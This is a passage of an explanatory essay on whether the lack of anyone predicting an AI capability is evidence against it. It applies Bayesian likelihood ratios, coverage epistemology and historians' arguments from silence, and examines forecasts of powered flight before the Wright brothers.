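# Does it count against a future AI capability that nobody predicted it?

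## The two arguments, and when silence is evidence

Technology forecasting means estimating whether and when a machine will be able to do something that no machine can yet do. In artificial intelligence (AI), such forecasts usually concern a capability, meaning something that a system demonstrably does, such as winning at chess or solving a mathematics olympiad problem. Forecasters predicted some capabilities well and expected others decades too early. Other capabilities surprised people, either because nobody had predicted them or because respected experts had recently called them impossible.

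People who argue about the future of AI draw opposite lessons from this record. Some hold that if a capability were near, somebody who understood the field would have said so, so a capability nobody has foreseen is unlikely to arrive. This is an argument from silence, the historians' term for an inference from the lack of any report. Others make the argument from surprise, which holds that experts have been surprised so often that their silence, or even their open doubt, is no evidence against a capability.

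Neither argument is right in general. Silence counts against a capability to the extent that people would have predicted it if it had been coming and kept quiet if it had not. This is true of only some capabilities. Occasionally, people are more likely to keep quiet if a capability is coming, and then their silence is a reason to expect it.

### The argument from silence

"Nobody predicted it, so it is unlikely" sounds weak when stated that simply. The stronger version starts from how capabilities are developed. A new one takes people, money and equipment, usually over years. The people who work on it have colleagues, rivals and funders, and some investors and reporters earn their living by finding out early what those people are doing. If the capability were close, there would be signs of it, and many people would have a motive to look for them and talk about them. Nobody has talked, so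 the capability is probably not close. Everyday reasoning often works like this. A column in the Illinois Times gives the example of a sports fan who worries that a team will trade its star player. As long as there is no news of a trade, the fan can reasonably believe that there has been none.

Logic textbooks have long listed this pattern as a fallacy, the "argument from ignorance". Oaksford and Bayindir trace this verdict to John Locke and point out that it must look odd to scientists, who draw conclusions from negative results all the time. They report experimental evidence that probability theory can account for the discrepancy. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, go further and argue from probability theory that, under certain conditions, the lack of any argument for a hypothesis is a good argument against it. Applied to forecasting, the idea is that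 if able people have considered a capability for years and none has produced a decent reason to expect it, their failure is a reason not to expect it.

People often mix a separate argument into the one about experts' silence. There are endlessly many things no machine can do, and only a few of them become possible in any decade, so one picked at random will probably not become possible soon. That would be true even if nobody had ever made a forecast, so it belongs in the starting probability. Anyone who includes it there and then cites it again to show how much experts' silence means has counted it twice.

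### The argument from surprise

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an influential version of this argument in a 2017 essay on why there will be no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that matches people across all intellectual work). He was answering people who thought AGI was too distant to prepare for and expected some later event to make it clear when to begin. He replied that key technologies have often seemed decades away just five years before they arrived, to the public, to most scientists and sometimes even to the people who went on to build them. His examples were powered flight and nuclear energy.

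Yudkowsky's explanation matters more than his examples. He argued that when scientists say a technology is fifty years off, they usually mean "I don't see how to do this." They can be in that position either fifty years or two years before the event, so the statement does not help to tell which is the case. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed project knows, while most experts have only average knowledge and cannot allow for ideas they have never heard of. They also judge difficulty by the tools they have now. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how old a neural-network result had to be before one computer-science graduate could reproduce it in a week, and the most common answer was five years. This was an informal poll of people whose credentials he did not know, but it illustrates how work that takes a research group months today may soon be routine, so a forecaster who extrapolates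 from today's effort will predict too late a date.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page of its online material, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, applies the argument to recent AI forecasts. In 2021 the community on Metaculus, a website where members forecast future events, expected the first truly general AI in 2049. Their forecast moved to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023. Superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

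These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when there is news, so a revised forecast isn't necessarily a bad one. The mistake would be to revise it in a direction that could have been foreseen. The examples here are also all cases where progress was faster than experts expected. To judge how far to trust experts, one would also need the cases where they expected too much.

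The careful form of the argument, though, does not depend on experts always erring in one direction. Yudkowsky says outright that a forecast of fifty years is no sign that the thing will happen in two. *If Anyone Builds It* likewise distinguishes not knowing the date from knowing that it is far off, and claims only that we don't know it. On this argument, expert doubt does not justify confidence in a late date, but it is not evidence for an early one either.

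### Silence, denial and low forecasts

Both arguments tend to conflate silence, denial and low forecasts, which differ as evidence. Silence means that nobody is on record predicting the capability would arrive, whether or not anybody asked for a prediction. Denial is a claim that the capability is impossible or very far off. A low forecast gives the capability a small probability or a late date.

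Someone who denies that a capability is possible has at least considered it, and often gives reasons that others can check. If the reason is a mistaken calculation, the denial loses its force, however eminent its author. Silence comes with no reasons. It may mean that a hundred specialists considered the capability and saw nothing in it, or that nobody thought of it. If the event happens, anyone who called it impossible was wrong, but a low forecast left room for it. Someone who gives 2.3% to each of a hundred unrelated events should expect two or three of them to happen, so a single such event does not prove the forecaster wrong, though it does count against them.

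How a forecast was made also matters. Yudkowsky recalls a conference panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far away. From the floor, he asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a pause, two panellists offered answers. One was a robot that puts away the contents of a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that take everyday knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored between 50 and 60%. Within months a result of about 70% appeared, so the prediction still stood when Yudkowsky wrote, but by a thinner margin than the panellist had probably expected.

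Yudkowsky concluded from the pause that no model of progress lay behind the panel's confidence about the distant future. This is one participant's memory of one afternoon, and careful people also hesitate before publicly committing to something checkable. But the episode does show that people may not make a forecast until someone asks for one. Before the question, the panel had made a broad denial about AGI and said nothing about dishwashers. Panelists then gave two elicited forecasts, meaning forecasts made in answer to a definite question.

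The forecasts experts give in surveys can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had presented work at two machine-learning conferences in 2015. In Yudkowsky's account of the results, the researchers put the 50% point for machines being able to take over every occupation 121 years away. A randomly chosen part of the sample was asked when machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than people, and put the 50% point 44 years away. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the date for tasks should not be earlier than the date for jobs. Since wording can shift the answer by some 77 years, a late date is weak evidence even when an expert gives it.

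### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, determines how far an observation should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule then takes one multiplication:

odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

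The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The probability of the claim equals its odds divided by one plus its odds.

Suppose the claim is that a certain capability will arrive within ten years, and nobody has predicted it. The effect of this silence on the claim's probability depends on the ratio of how likely silence is if the capability is coming to how likely it is if it isn't, not on how common silence is overall. If silence is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays the same. If silence is less likely when the capability is coming, the ratio is below 1 and the probability falls. If it is more likely, the ratio is above 1 and the probability rises.

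In Yudkowsky's explanation, expert doubt has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because experts are about as likely to say "I don't see how to do this" two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before it.

Could the ratio for silence be exactly 1? Not for anyone who would treat a prediction as evidence. Before looking at the record, a person knows that it will contain either a prediction or silence, and each outcome would leave them with some new probability. The present probability must equal the average of the two new ones, each weighted by how likely its outcome is:

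P(coming) = P(prediction) × P(coming, given a prediction) + P(silence) × P(coming, given silence)

If a prediction would raise the probability of a capability, silence must lower it, because the initial probability is the average of the probabilities after a prediction and after silence, weighted by how likely each is. The drop after silence equals the rise after a prediction multiplied by P(prediction)/P(silence), so when predictions are rare the drop is tiny but not zero.

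A person who would take notice if a leading researcher announced that a capability was two years away cannot also hold that the lack of any such announcement means nothing. The only consistent way to give the silence zero weight is to ignore the announcement too. Yudkowsky comes close to doing so. He wrote that if some past forecaster did say "decades" when it was decades and "five years" when it was five, nobody could have picked that forecaster out from the noise. This position is coherent, but it is more radical than most people who cite the failures of experts intend.

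### Three worked examples

All the numbers in these examples are invented, and each example starts from a probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25.

In the first case, hardly anyone in the field makes forecasts. The chance that somebody will have predicted the capability is 2% if it is coming and 1% if it is not. A prediction therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.5 and the probability from 20% to 33%. Silence has a likelihood ratio of 98/99, which lowers the probability only from 20% to 19.8%, so the argument from surprise is almost entirely right here.

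Next, suppose an informed panel is asked to list the capabilities that will arrive within ten years, and nobody names this one. If the panel would omit it 10% of the time when it was coming and 80% of the time when it was not, the ratio is 1/8 and the odds fall to about 0.031, a probability of 3%. The argument from silence works here because the panel would rarely miss a coming capability. If the panel would miss one 40% of the time, the ratio would be 1/2 and the probability would fall only to 11%.

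In the last example, the people who would know have reasons to keep quiet. Developers who are close to the capability hide it from competitors, while those who are nowhere near it talk freely to attract staff and money. Suppose silence is 90% likely if the capability is coming and 60% likely if it is not. The ratio is 1.5, which raises the odds to 0.375 and the probability to 27%. Public talk of an imminent breakthrough would then be evidence against the capability coming, because its ratio is 0.1/0.4, and would lower the probability to 6%.

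| | Silence if coming | Silence if not coming | Likelihood ratio of silence | From 20%, after silence | From 20%, after a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions are rare | 98% | 99% | 0.99 | 19.8% | 33% |
| Informed panel, asked | 10% | 80% | 0.125 | 3% | 53% |
| Developers hide what is near | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |

The prior chance of silence is 66% with both the panel and the secretive developers. An observer who knew only that nobody had said anything, and that this was not very surprising, could not tell whether the probability of the capability should fall to 3%, as it should with the panel, or rise to 27%, as it should with the secretive developers.

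The panel example also shows that silence is strong evidence against a capability only if people would probably have predicted it had it been coming. Even if nobody ever predicted a capability that wasn't coming, silence would only multiply the odds that a capability is coming by the chance that people would have missed it. If they had a 10% chance of predicting it, silence can lower a 20% probability to no less than about 18%. If they had a 90% chance, silence can lower it to a little over 2%.

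### Coverage

Whether people would have a 90% chance of catching it depends on what the philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls coverage. A person has coverage on a subject when some group of informants can be relied on to discover facts of that kind quickly and report them, and when the reports reach that person. Goldberg works on the general form of this question in *Relying on Others* (2010) and in a chapter whose title states the inference that coverage makes sound, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011).

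Goldberg set five conditions: there is a source the person relies on, the source is reliable in finding out and reporting such things, enough time has passed for it to do so, it has been silent, and the person would have noticed a report had there been one. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, combine the first three into a single condition of epistemic coverage. Goldberg wrote of sources that investigate and report, which suits journalists. Pedersen and Kallestrup require only that a source track whether something is the case and make the evidence available, so the condition can cover eyesight as well as newspapers. This change is useful for forecasting because a series of test scores can also serve as a source. If a capability ought to show up early as rising scores, flat scores are the relevant kind of silence.

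In its strongest form, coverage means that for a high proportion of the claims in some domain, a person has evidence for a claim from the source if and only if the claim is true. Pedersen and Kallestrup show that in such a domain, the absence of evidence good enough to justify believing a claim is itself evidence good enough to justify disbelieving it. Technology forecasters would meet this demanding standard if they predicted nearly all the capabilities that arrive and few of those that do not. When coverage is only partial, the lack of a prediction is still some evidence against a capability, and the likelihood ratio measures how much.

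For a past event, such as a player's trade or the end of a war, the sufficient interval starts at the event, but for a capability that does not yet exist, it starts when the first signs appear that a competent observer could read. If those signs appear two years before the capability does, experts' silence ten years before is almost no evidence against it, even if the experts were perfectly placed and perfectly frank. Yudkowsky's claim that breakthroughs look remote until very late amounts to a claim that the interval is short.

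Levy (2026) argues in *Social Epistemic Warrant?* that coverage is reliable for the broad outlines of matters of public importance, but not for finer details or specialist findings. Suppose a video claims that doubling carbon dioxide would cause between 2.45 and 3.98 degrees of warming, rather than between 2.5 and 4. A layperson cannot dismiss the claim by reasoning that they would have heard if it were true, because a revision that small would not make the news. The same goes for a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini, since few people outside the field would report it. An ordinary newspaper reader might well expect to hear if most AI researchers thought AGI was a year away. But they could not count on hearing about a narrower capability, such as finding a certain sort of software flaw, even if specialists had been discussing it openly for years.

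Levy adds a point that bears on both arguments. Whether a person has coverage depends on facts about the informants and the channels, and a person can be wrong about those facts without feeling any different. A friend of the Illinois Times columnist flatly denied that extreme poverty in the world had fallen over two decades, saying he would have heard if it had. Extreme poverty had fallen, but the fall got rather little news coverage. The friend's reasoning had the same form as the sports fan's, and he presumably felt just as sure.

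Coverage also makes it easy to dismiss a claim. Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, treats such dismissal as a special case of the ways people close an argument, one that needs very little exchange between the parties. That is convenient for rumours, but it stops working for a forecast once somebody has given reasons to expect the capability. There is then no silence to reason from, and the reasons need an answer.

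### What historians and fossil hunters do with absence

Historians face this problem whenever a chronicle fails to mention an event. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* sets out and extends Timothy McGrew's 2014 probabilistic treatment of the historians' argument from silence. McGrew considers three probabilities: that the author would have noticed the event if it happened, that the author would have recorded it having noticed it, and that the record would have survived and come to the attention of modern historians. Their product approximates the chance that historians would now have a report of the event if it happened.

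Silence can be weak evidence even when each link in the argument is more likely than not to hold, because the three probabilities are multiplied. If the chance that the event did not happen starts at 50% and each probability is 0.9, silence raises that chance to 79%. If each probability is 0.67, their product is about 0.3, and silence raises the chance to just under 60%.

Milstead's own subject is a Victorian argument from silence with more steps. Walter Cassels reasoned that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John as authoritative texts, because the later historian Eusebius does not report that Papias mentioned them. J. B. Lightfoot objected to inferring what Papias did not know from Eusebius's failure to say that Papias mentioned it. The strength of the inference depends on six probabilities, because each man had to notice the relevant evidence and record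 it, and his record had to survive. If each probability is 0.95, Eusebius's silence raises an even chance that Cassels was right to almost 79%, but if each is 0.6, the silence barely changes that chance.

"Nobody predicted it" usually has Lightfoot's structure. People who say it have seldom read the technical journals, grant proposals and conference talks of the period. They have read later accounts that mention no prediction, and they infer from that silence that the experts made none.

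John Lange, who examined the historians' argument in 1966, doubted that anyone could establish the probabilities empirically, since the event in question may be the only one of its type. He concluded that historians must go on relying on hunches. Milstead's answer is to try a range of values, from the weakest that one can reasonably grant to the strongest, and see whether the conclusion holds throughout. This seems right for forecasts as well, and if silence matters only at the strongest values, it is weak evidence.

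The slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which the astronomer Carl Sagan made popular, would forbid all of these calculations. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined it in 2009 with the example of fossils. Biologists who fail to find an intermediate form between two species have some evidence that the species had separate ancestors, he found, but very weak evidence, because animals rarely fossilise and people rarely find the fossils. Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, adapts Sober's model to archaeology with two quantities: the chance a of detecting a trace that exists, and the chance q that a stray trace lies at the site although nobody lived there in the period. He divides the probability of finding nothing at an empty site by the probability of finding nothing at an inhabited one, which gives

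(1 − aq)/(1 − a)

This is the inverse of the likelihood ratio, so a larger value means stronger evidence of absence. With a and q both at 0.1, as in the hunt for rare fossils, it is 1.1. With a at 0.8, as in a careful excavation, it is 4.6. A failed search would lower a starting probability of 20% to 18.5% in the fossil case and to about 5% in the excavation. McGrew concluded, more generally, that an argument from silence can be arbitrarily strong, since the ratio grows without bound as detection approaches certainty.

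Forecasting has stray traces too. Enthusiasts predict many things that never happen, so some prediction may turn up whether or not the capability is coming. If q is 0.9 instead of 0.1, the careful excavation gives a ratio of only 1.4. Where bold predictions are common, finding one or finding none is weak evidence about whether the capability is coming.

Archaeologists accept inferences from missing evidence more readily than other students of the past because they can dig for that evidence. In the early 1930s the archaeologist Marquet-Krause excavated Et-Tell, the mound that scholars identified with the biblical city of Ai, and reported no remains from the Middle or Late Bronze Age. That persuaded many of her contemporaries that the conquest of Ai described in the Book of Joshua had not happened, and an expanded excavation thirty years later confirmed her result. But Wallach warns against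 drawing a general conclusion from a local search. For many years archaeologists held that people reached the Americas no earlier than about 13,500 years ago, because site after site contained nothing older. Later finds at other sites have put that date in serious doubt. Similarly, a forecaster who has read every published paper in a field and found no hint of a capability has searched only the published work. Extending the conclusion to unpublished work inside companies is a separate and shakier inference.

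Not everyone accepts that absence counts only where evidence was highly expected. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer observes that scientists who study the deep past use absence even when they had little hope of finding anything, and defends the practice because it helps them investigate the auxiliary assumptions around a hypothesis. Similarly, forecasters' silence could be worth investigating even if it barely changes the probability, because it prompts us to ask why nobody spoke. This view is compatible with using the likelihood ratio, since it gives us a reason to find out what the ratio is.

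### Four questions to put to any silence

Goldberg's conditions and McGrew's probabilities overlap a good deal. For forecasts of technology, they reduce to four questions: was anyone in a position to know, did they look, would they have said so, and would we have heard?

People are placed to know that a capability is coming if they can see the signs and interpret them. Being eminent in the field is not enough. If the decisive ideas are inside one laboratory, the relevant experts are the people who work there, and the silence of even a thousand professors elsewhere adds little evidence. For some capabilities nobody is placed to know, because even the builders do not know what their system will do until they run it.

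Specialists who could have seen the signs of a capability may never have looked for them. An elicited forecast helps because asking experts about a specific capability makes them consider it at least briefly. If nobody asked, a lack of predictions may reflect only a lack of curiosity. The question has to be about the capability itself, because experts who have answered a question about AGI have not necessarily considered whether a machine could do a given kind of mathematics.

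Whether people would have said so depends on their motives, which can conflict. Using a probabilistic model of people who fail to deny unflattering claims, Madsen and Yousefi suggest that a source's silence often reflects such a conflict. A researcher who privately expects a breakthrough may want credit for predicting it but fear looking foolish, or may have promised an employer to say nothing. Fear of looking foolish can silence a whole group. In 1968 the psychologists Latané and Darley sat students in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. With two actors present who pretended not to care, only 10% did. Of eight groups of three real students, five never reported the smoke. Yudkowsky interprets this as each person looking to the others for a cue and seeing only people staying calm.

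The smoke experiment also bears on how much weight to give the silence of several experts. Suppose that one expert's silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.9. The silence of ten experts who judged independently would have a combined ratio of about 0.35, enough to lower a probability of 20% to 8%. Ten experts who were watching one another, or who had read the same three papers, might count for hardly more than one, which would leave the probability near 18%.

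An expert's prediction may also never have reached the person who is now reasoning about the record, for example because it was made in a classified report or an unrecorded conversation. Pedersen and Kallestrup use Axel Gelfert's term "epistemic penetration" for the requirement that evidence spread beyond the source that first picks it up. Sometimes a more thorough search is enough, because the prediction may be in a journal that nobody has checked.

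Each of the four answers can be given as the probability that its link holds, assuming that the capability is coming and that the earlier links have held. These probabilities multiply, as McGrew's do. If all four are 0.9, the chance of a known prediction is about 66%, and silence can lower the probability that the capability is coming from 20% to about 8%. If all four are 0.67, silence can lower it only to about 17%. If three are 0.9 and one is 0.1, it can lower it only to almost 19%. Because one weak link is enough to make silence weak evidence, anyone defending an argument from silence should begin with the link that looks weakest.

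These figures give silence the most weight it could have as evidence against a capability, because they assume that nobody would predict a capability that was not coming. The actual ratio also depends on how likely people would be to predict the capability if it were not coming. The more likely that is, the less silence counts against the capability. If people would be more likely to predict it when it was not coming than when it was, as in the example of the secretive developers, who talk less when they have something to hide, the ratio is above 1 and silence makes the capability somewhat more likely.

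## Powered flight: denials by scientists, newspapers and an inventor

On 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk in North Carolina, Wilbur and Orville Wright made four flights in a powered aeroplane. The longest lasted 59 seconds and covered over half a mile through the air, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*. People who argue from past surprises often start with these flights because several prominent people had recently called powered flight impossible or very remote.

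People wrote about human flight long before that date. Aviation Quotations, an online collection, includes Roger Bacon's description of a machine with beating wings from about 1250. It also quotes the French academician Lalande, who declared in May 1782 that no man could possibly rise into the air and float there, eighteen months before two men went up from Paris in a balloon. By the 1890s, people said "a man might as well try to fly" when they meant that something could not be done, according to Wilbur Wright's 1909 testimony, recorded in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*. On Christmas Eve 1897, the Washington Post stated that "man can't fly", according to the FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness*. The Post's line gave no reasons, but some of the other deniers did, and a reader of the time could have checked them.

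### Newcomb's argument from size

The most careful denial came from Simon Newcomb, an American astronomer with a worldwide reputation. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (McClure's Magazine, September 1901), he argued that nobody could build a machine to carry even one man through the air at will without first discovering "some new metal or some new force".

Unless people learned to control gravity, he reasoned, an aircraft must either float like a balloon or hold itself up with wings. He allowed that a steerable balloon might work but thought it useless for ordinary transport, since it would have a thousand times the bulk of a train carrying the same weight. For winged machines he asked the reader to imagine two of identical design, one twice as large as the other in every dimension. Weight grows with volume, so the larger machine weighs 2³ = 8 times as much. Wing surface grows only with area,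 so it has 2² = 4 times as much wing, and each square foot must hold up twice the weight. For a machine enlarged by any factor s:

weight per unit of wing area grows as s³/s² = s

A bigger engine would not help, because its power would grow more than fourfold but less than eightfold. The builder could make the large machine's parts as thin as the small one's, but then, Newcomb wrote, "we should lose in strength". He concluded that the smallest possible machine would fly first, that a watchmaker would build it, and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He saw the same pattern in animals. Most fliers are insects, and the largest flier, the condor, weighs much less than a man and reportedly struggles to fly after a large meal.

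Newcomb's geometry is correct, and the Wrights had run into the problem as boys. In testimony quoted by American Heritage, Orville recalled that their copies of a toy flying machine flew well but a much larger version did not. Newcomb made his mistakes in reasoning from the geometry to his conclusion about the watchmaker.

One was that comparing a large machine with a small one does not show how large is too large. He needed figures for engines and wings to work that out, and he gave none. Some were available that month. On 18 September 1901 the engineer Octave Chanute introduced Wilbur to the Western Society of Engineers in Chicago, where Wilbur gave the talk printed as *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901). Chanute told the audience that fifteen years earlier the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, and gas engines much more. Builders had since reduced steam engines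 to 10 pounds per horsepower and gas engines to between 12½ and 15.

It became clear only later how much an aeroplane could lift per horsepower. Early French Flight (2017) reproduces a statement, apparently by the Wrights after they had flown, that a well-designed aeroplane could carry 30 kilograms, or 66 pounds, per horsepower. If that means the whole weight, the engine of fifteen years before, at 60 pounds per horsepower, would have left 6 pounds per horsepower for the wings, frame, fuel and pilot. An engine weighing 15 pounds per horsepower left 51. The statement also includes the claim that engines designed fifty years earlier would have been good enough. That is hard to reconcile with Chanute's figures, but on either account engines were light enough by 1901.

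Newcomb also wrongly assumed that thin parts must make a weak machine. He pictured the wing as a rigid sheet of metal, twenty metres square and a millimetre thick. Chanute had already built a glider with two wings, one above the other, that got its strength from bracing like that of a truss bridge. The Wrights adopted this design. Their 1900 glider had 165 square feet of wing and weighed 52 pounds, and their 1901 glider had about 300 square feet and weighed 98. A scaled-up copy of the 1900 glider with that much wing would have weighed more than 120 pounds, but the actual weight grew about as fast as the wing area. Two gliders are a small sample, but they show that a larger glider did not have to be a scaled-up copy of a smaller one.

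Newcomb's conclusion also conflicted with two earlier achievements that he did not mention. Wilbur told the engineers in Chicago that nearly eight years earlier a machine weighing 8,000 pounds had lifted itself from the ground and kept up a speed of 30 to 40 miles per hour. It failed only because its builder could not balance or steer it. The builder was evidently the inventor Hiram Maxim, who recalled that when he began his experiments, few people believed a large machine could lift itself at all. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made some two thousand glides on wings that carried his own weight.

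In October 1903 Newcomb returned to the subject in the Independent, a weekly magazine. According to a newspaper summary, *The Prospects for Flying*, he repeated his argument from size. He also raised a new objection, which Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints. He argued that speed alone keeps an aeroplane up, so it could not stop without falling "a dead mass". The Wrights had dealt with this in 1900. They landed their glider on sand at more than 20 miles per hour, with the operator lying flat, and neither he nor the machine was harmed.

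In the same Independent article, Newcomb thought it quite likely that the twentieth century would find natural forces to carry people between continents faster than any bird, as Today in Science History quotes him, so he did not deny that people would ever fly. In his best-known sentence, which Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted against him, he denies only that known materials, machines and forces could let men "fly long distances". A flight of 59 seconds refuted what he wrote in 1901 about carrying a man at all, but refuting the claim about distance took flights like Atwood's.

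### Langley's crashes and the million years

Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, tried to fly a piloted aeroplane over the Potomac on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December. According to Now I Know's *A Million Years, Give or Take*, a catapult launched the machine both times and it dropped straight into the river, but the pilot, Charles Manly, was unhurt.

Two days after the first crash, the New York Times ran an editorial headed "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". Its writer called the trial a "ridiculous fiasco", as quoted in IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly for a Million Years*. The writer reasoned that if a bird with rudimentary wings needed a thousand years to become a good flier, and a bird with none needed ten thousand, then mathematicians and mechanics might build a flying machine in one to ten million years. The Wrights flew 69 days later,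 according to EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* (2019).

The writer was clearly enjoying himself, and his numbers hardly count as a forecast. He made up the figures for birds and gave no reason for multiplying them by a thousand. He also didn't explain why engineers, who can study a bird and measure its wing, should be slower than natural selection. The longer extract in If Anyone Builds It contains one physical reason, a closing remark about "the existing relation between weight and strength in inorganic materials". Newcomb raised the same difficulty, so treating the astronomer and the newspaper as independent evidence against flight would count one argument twice.

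After Langley's second crash, a Times editorial advised him to give up and turn to more useful work because "Life is short" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky*, 2011). Someone who expected others to fly within ten years could have agreed, since the advice was about how Langley should spend his time.

The crashes themselves were weak evidence against flight being near, because early machines usually fail whether or not success is near. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two such failures were 85% likely if somebody was going to fly within ten years and 95% likely if nobody was. The failures would then lower a 50% probability of flight within ten years to about 47%.

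### What Wilbur Wright said in 1901

Wilbur Wright's own doubts seem a stronger reason to distrust expert predictions, since he was as close to achieving flight as anyone alive. Accounts of what he said differ. In Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, he tells Orville that flight is fifty years away, but in the online material for the book Yudkowsky later wrote with Soares, the figure is a thousand years.

The earliest record appears to be a speech Wilbur gave in Paris on 5 November 1908, when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France. According to Aviation Quotations, he confessed that he had told Orville in 1901 "that men would not fly for 50 years", and said the shock of being wrong had made him avoid all predictions since. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* has slightly different wording and no source. The figure of a thousand years comes from Orville's later memory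 of the conversation. In another account, Wilbur said he had predicted that flight would come, but not in the brothers' lifetime. Fifty years is the better supported figure, because Wilbur was 34 in 1901 and the rest of his lifetime would have been close to that.

Even so, this is Wilbur Wright's memory of a remark from seven years before, told as a joke against himself. The end of the joke was untrue, because in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, written about ten months before the speech, he stood by his prediction that anybody else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently.

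He made the 1901 remark at the end of a bad season. The new glider lifted less than published tables indicated it would, and twisting its wings, which was supposed to keep it level, sometimes had the opposite effect. Four weeks after leaving camp, he told engineers in Chicago that two of the three difficulties, wings and engines, were "to a certain extent solved". He said that once somebody worked out the third, how to balance and steer, "the age of flying machines will have arrived." That autumn the brothers tested more than two hundred wing shapes in a wind tunnel built in their bicycle shop.

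The remark therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that a breakthrough can look remote even to the person about to make it. But it is not evidence that an insider's despair is a hopeful sign. There is a selection effect, because nobody collects the remarks of inventors who despaired and then failed.

### The people who expected flight

Confident predictions of flight were common too, and many came far too early. George Cayley, an English pioneer of the theory of flight, wrote to the Journal of Natural Philosophy in 1809 that he was "perfectly confident" people would soon travel by air with their families and goods, at 20 to 100 miles per hour. He was about right on speed, but powered flight took another 94 years. In 1891 a newspaper article, *War and Aerial Ships*, quoted an expert who treated the speed of the future flying machine as merely a matter of its propeller's size and speed.

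Some people who predicted flight used worse physics than Newcomb did. The English clergyman John Wilkins argued in 1640 that size was no obstacle to a flying chariot, since an eagle flies as well as a gnat. Size does matter, although he was right that people could build a flying machine. People had predicted flight so often over the centuries that one more prediction was hardly evidence of anything.

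Lilienthal and Chanute had more to offer because they had built machines and published what happened. Lilienthal glided from hilltops, sometimes for more than 1,000 feet, and compiled the tables of air pressure that later builders used. The Wrights estimated that he had spent only about five hours in the air over five years, which persuaded them that lack of practice was the main obstacle. Newcomb wanted inventors to start with an insect-sized flyer and then try one a little larger. *Chanute Experiments* instead recommended full-sized machines with a person aboard, because models "seldom fly twice alike" in the open air. Yet in 1901 Chanute was far less optimistic than Cayley had been, seeing "some hope" that people would eventually fly, for limited purposes at least.

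### The four questions

Only the few people who had built and flown gliders were in a position to know. Newcomb was a distinguished scientist in another field, and even within aeronautics it was hard to tell who was ahead. Lienhard read an aeronautical journal from January 1903 and found a field advancing quickly, with no sign of the Wrights.

Chanute said that until recently most engineers had avoided studying flight because of "the odium attached to that study", and the few who did look into it soon decided that engines were too heavy. They had good grounds for this in 1886. The figures had changed by 1901, but anyone who had stopped following the subject would still have been saying that engines were too heavy.

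The same scorn must have kept some hopeful engineers quiet. But Chanute and Wilbur spoke openly, and the engineers' society printed Wilbur's talk that December, so a reader in 1902 could have found it.

Many people disbelieved reports of the Wrights' flights for years after the brothers had succeeded. By October 1905 they were flying for half an hour at a time. Kelly (1955), in *They Wouldn't Believe*, argues that they had not hidden their work and that journalists could not believe it. When Wilbur flew in France in August 1908, The Spectator (1908) noted that the French had generally disbelieved the earlier reports. Griffith Brewer, in *Wilbur Wright* (1912), remembered going to Le Mans to see for himself what he and others had doubted. For more than four years, a newspaper reader who reasoned that he would have heard if men were flying would have been wrong. In Goldberg's terms he lacked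 coverage, because the people he relied on for news would not pass on something they thought impossible.

### What a reader in 1902 should have believed

Newcomb had a good reply to anyone who dismissed him by listing earlier scientists who had wrongly called things impossible. He wrote that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" was not a sound inference about a wonder people had long sought and never found. He cited an expedition Congress had sent to Texas to make rain with explosives. Enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called the plan absurd, but the scientists were right. A record of scientists' denials should include correct ones like these as well as Newcomb's.

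A long record of failure counts against an invention when the next attempt will be much like the earlier ones, but by 1902 the next attempt at powered flight would be different. Earlier inventors had far heavier engines and almost no practice in the air, so their failures were weak evidence of what a builder with a light engine and a glider he could control might do. Anyone who compared Newcomb's article with Chanute's figures could see that the argument from size did not rule out a machine that carried a man, and so had no reason to think powered flight much less likely just because Newcomb was eminent.

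There were still reasons for caution. Lilienthal and the English engineer Percy Pilcher had both died after falls from their gliders. Wilbur had also overestimated the lift of his wings. According to Lilienthal's tables, the 1900 glider should have carried a man at an angle of 3 degrees in a wind of 21 miles per hour, but it needed nearly 20 degrees even at 25 miles per hour. A careful reader could reasonably have put the chance of powered flight within ten years at a third or a half. To put it at one in a hundred, he would have needed a better argument than any Newcomb or the Times had offered. He could not have learned from anything in print that powered flight would happen the following year.

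## Nuclear energy: a silence that came from secrecy

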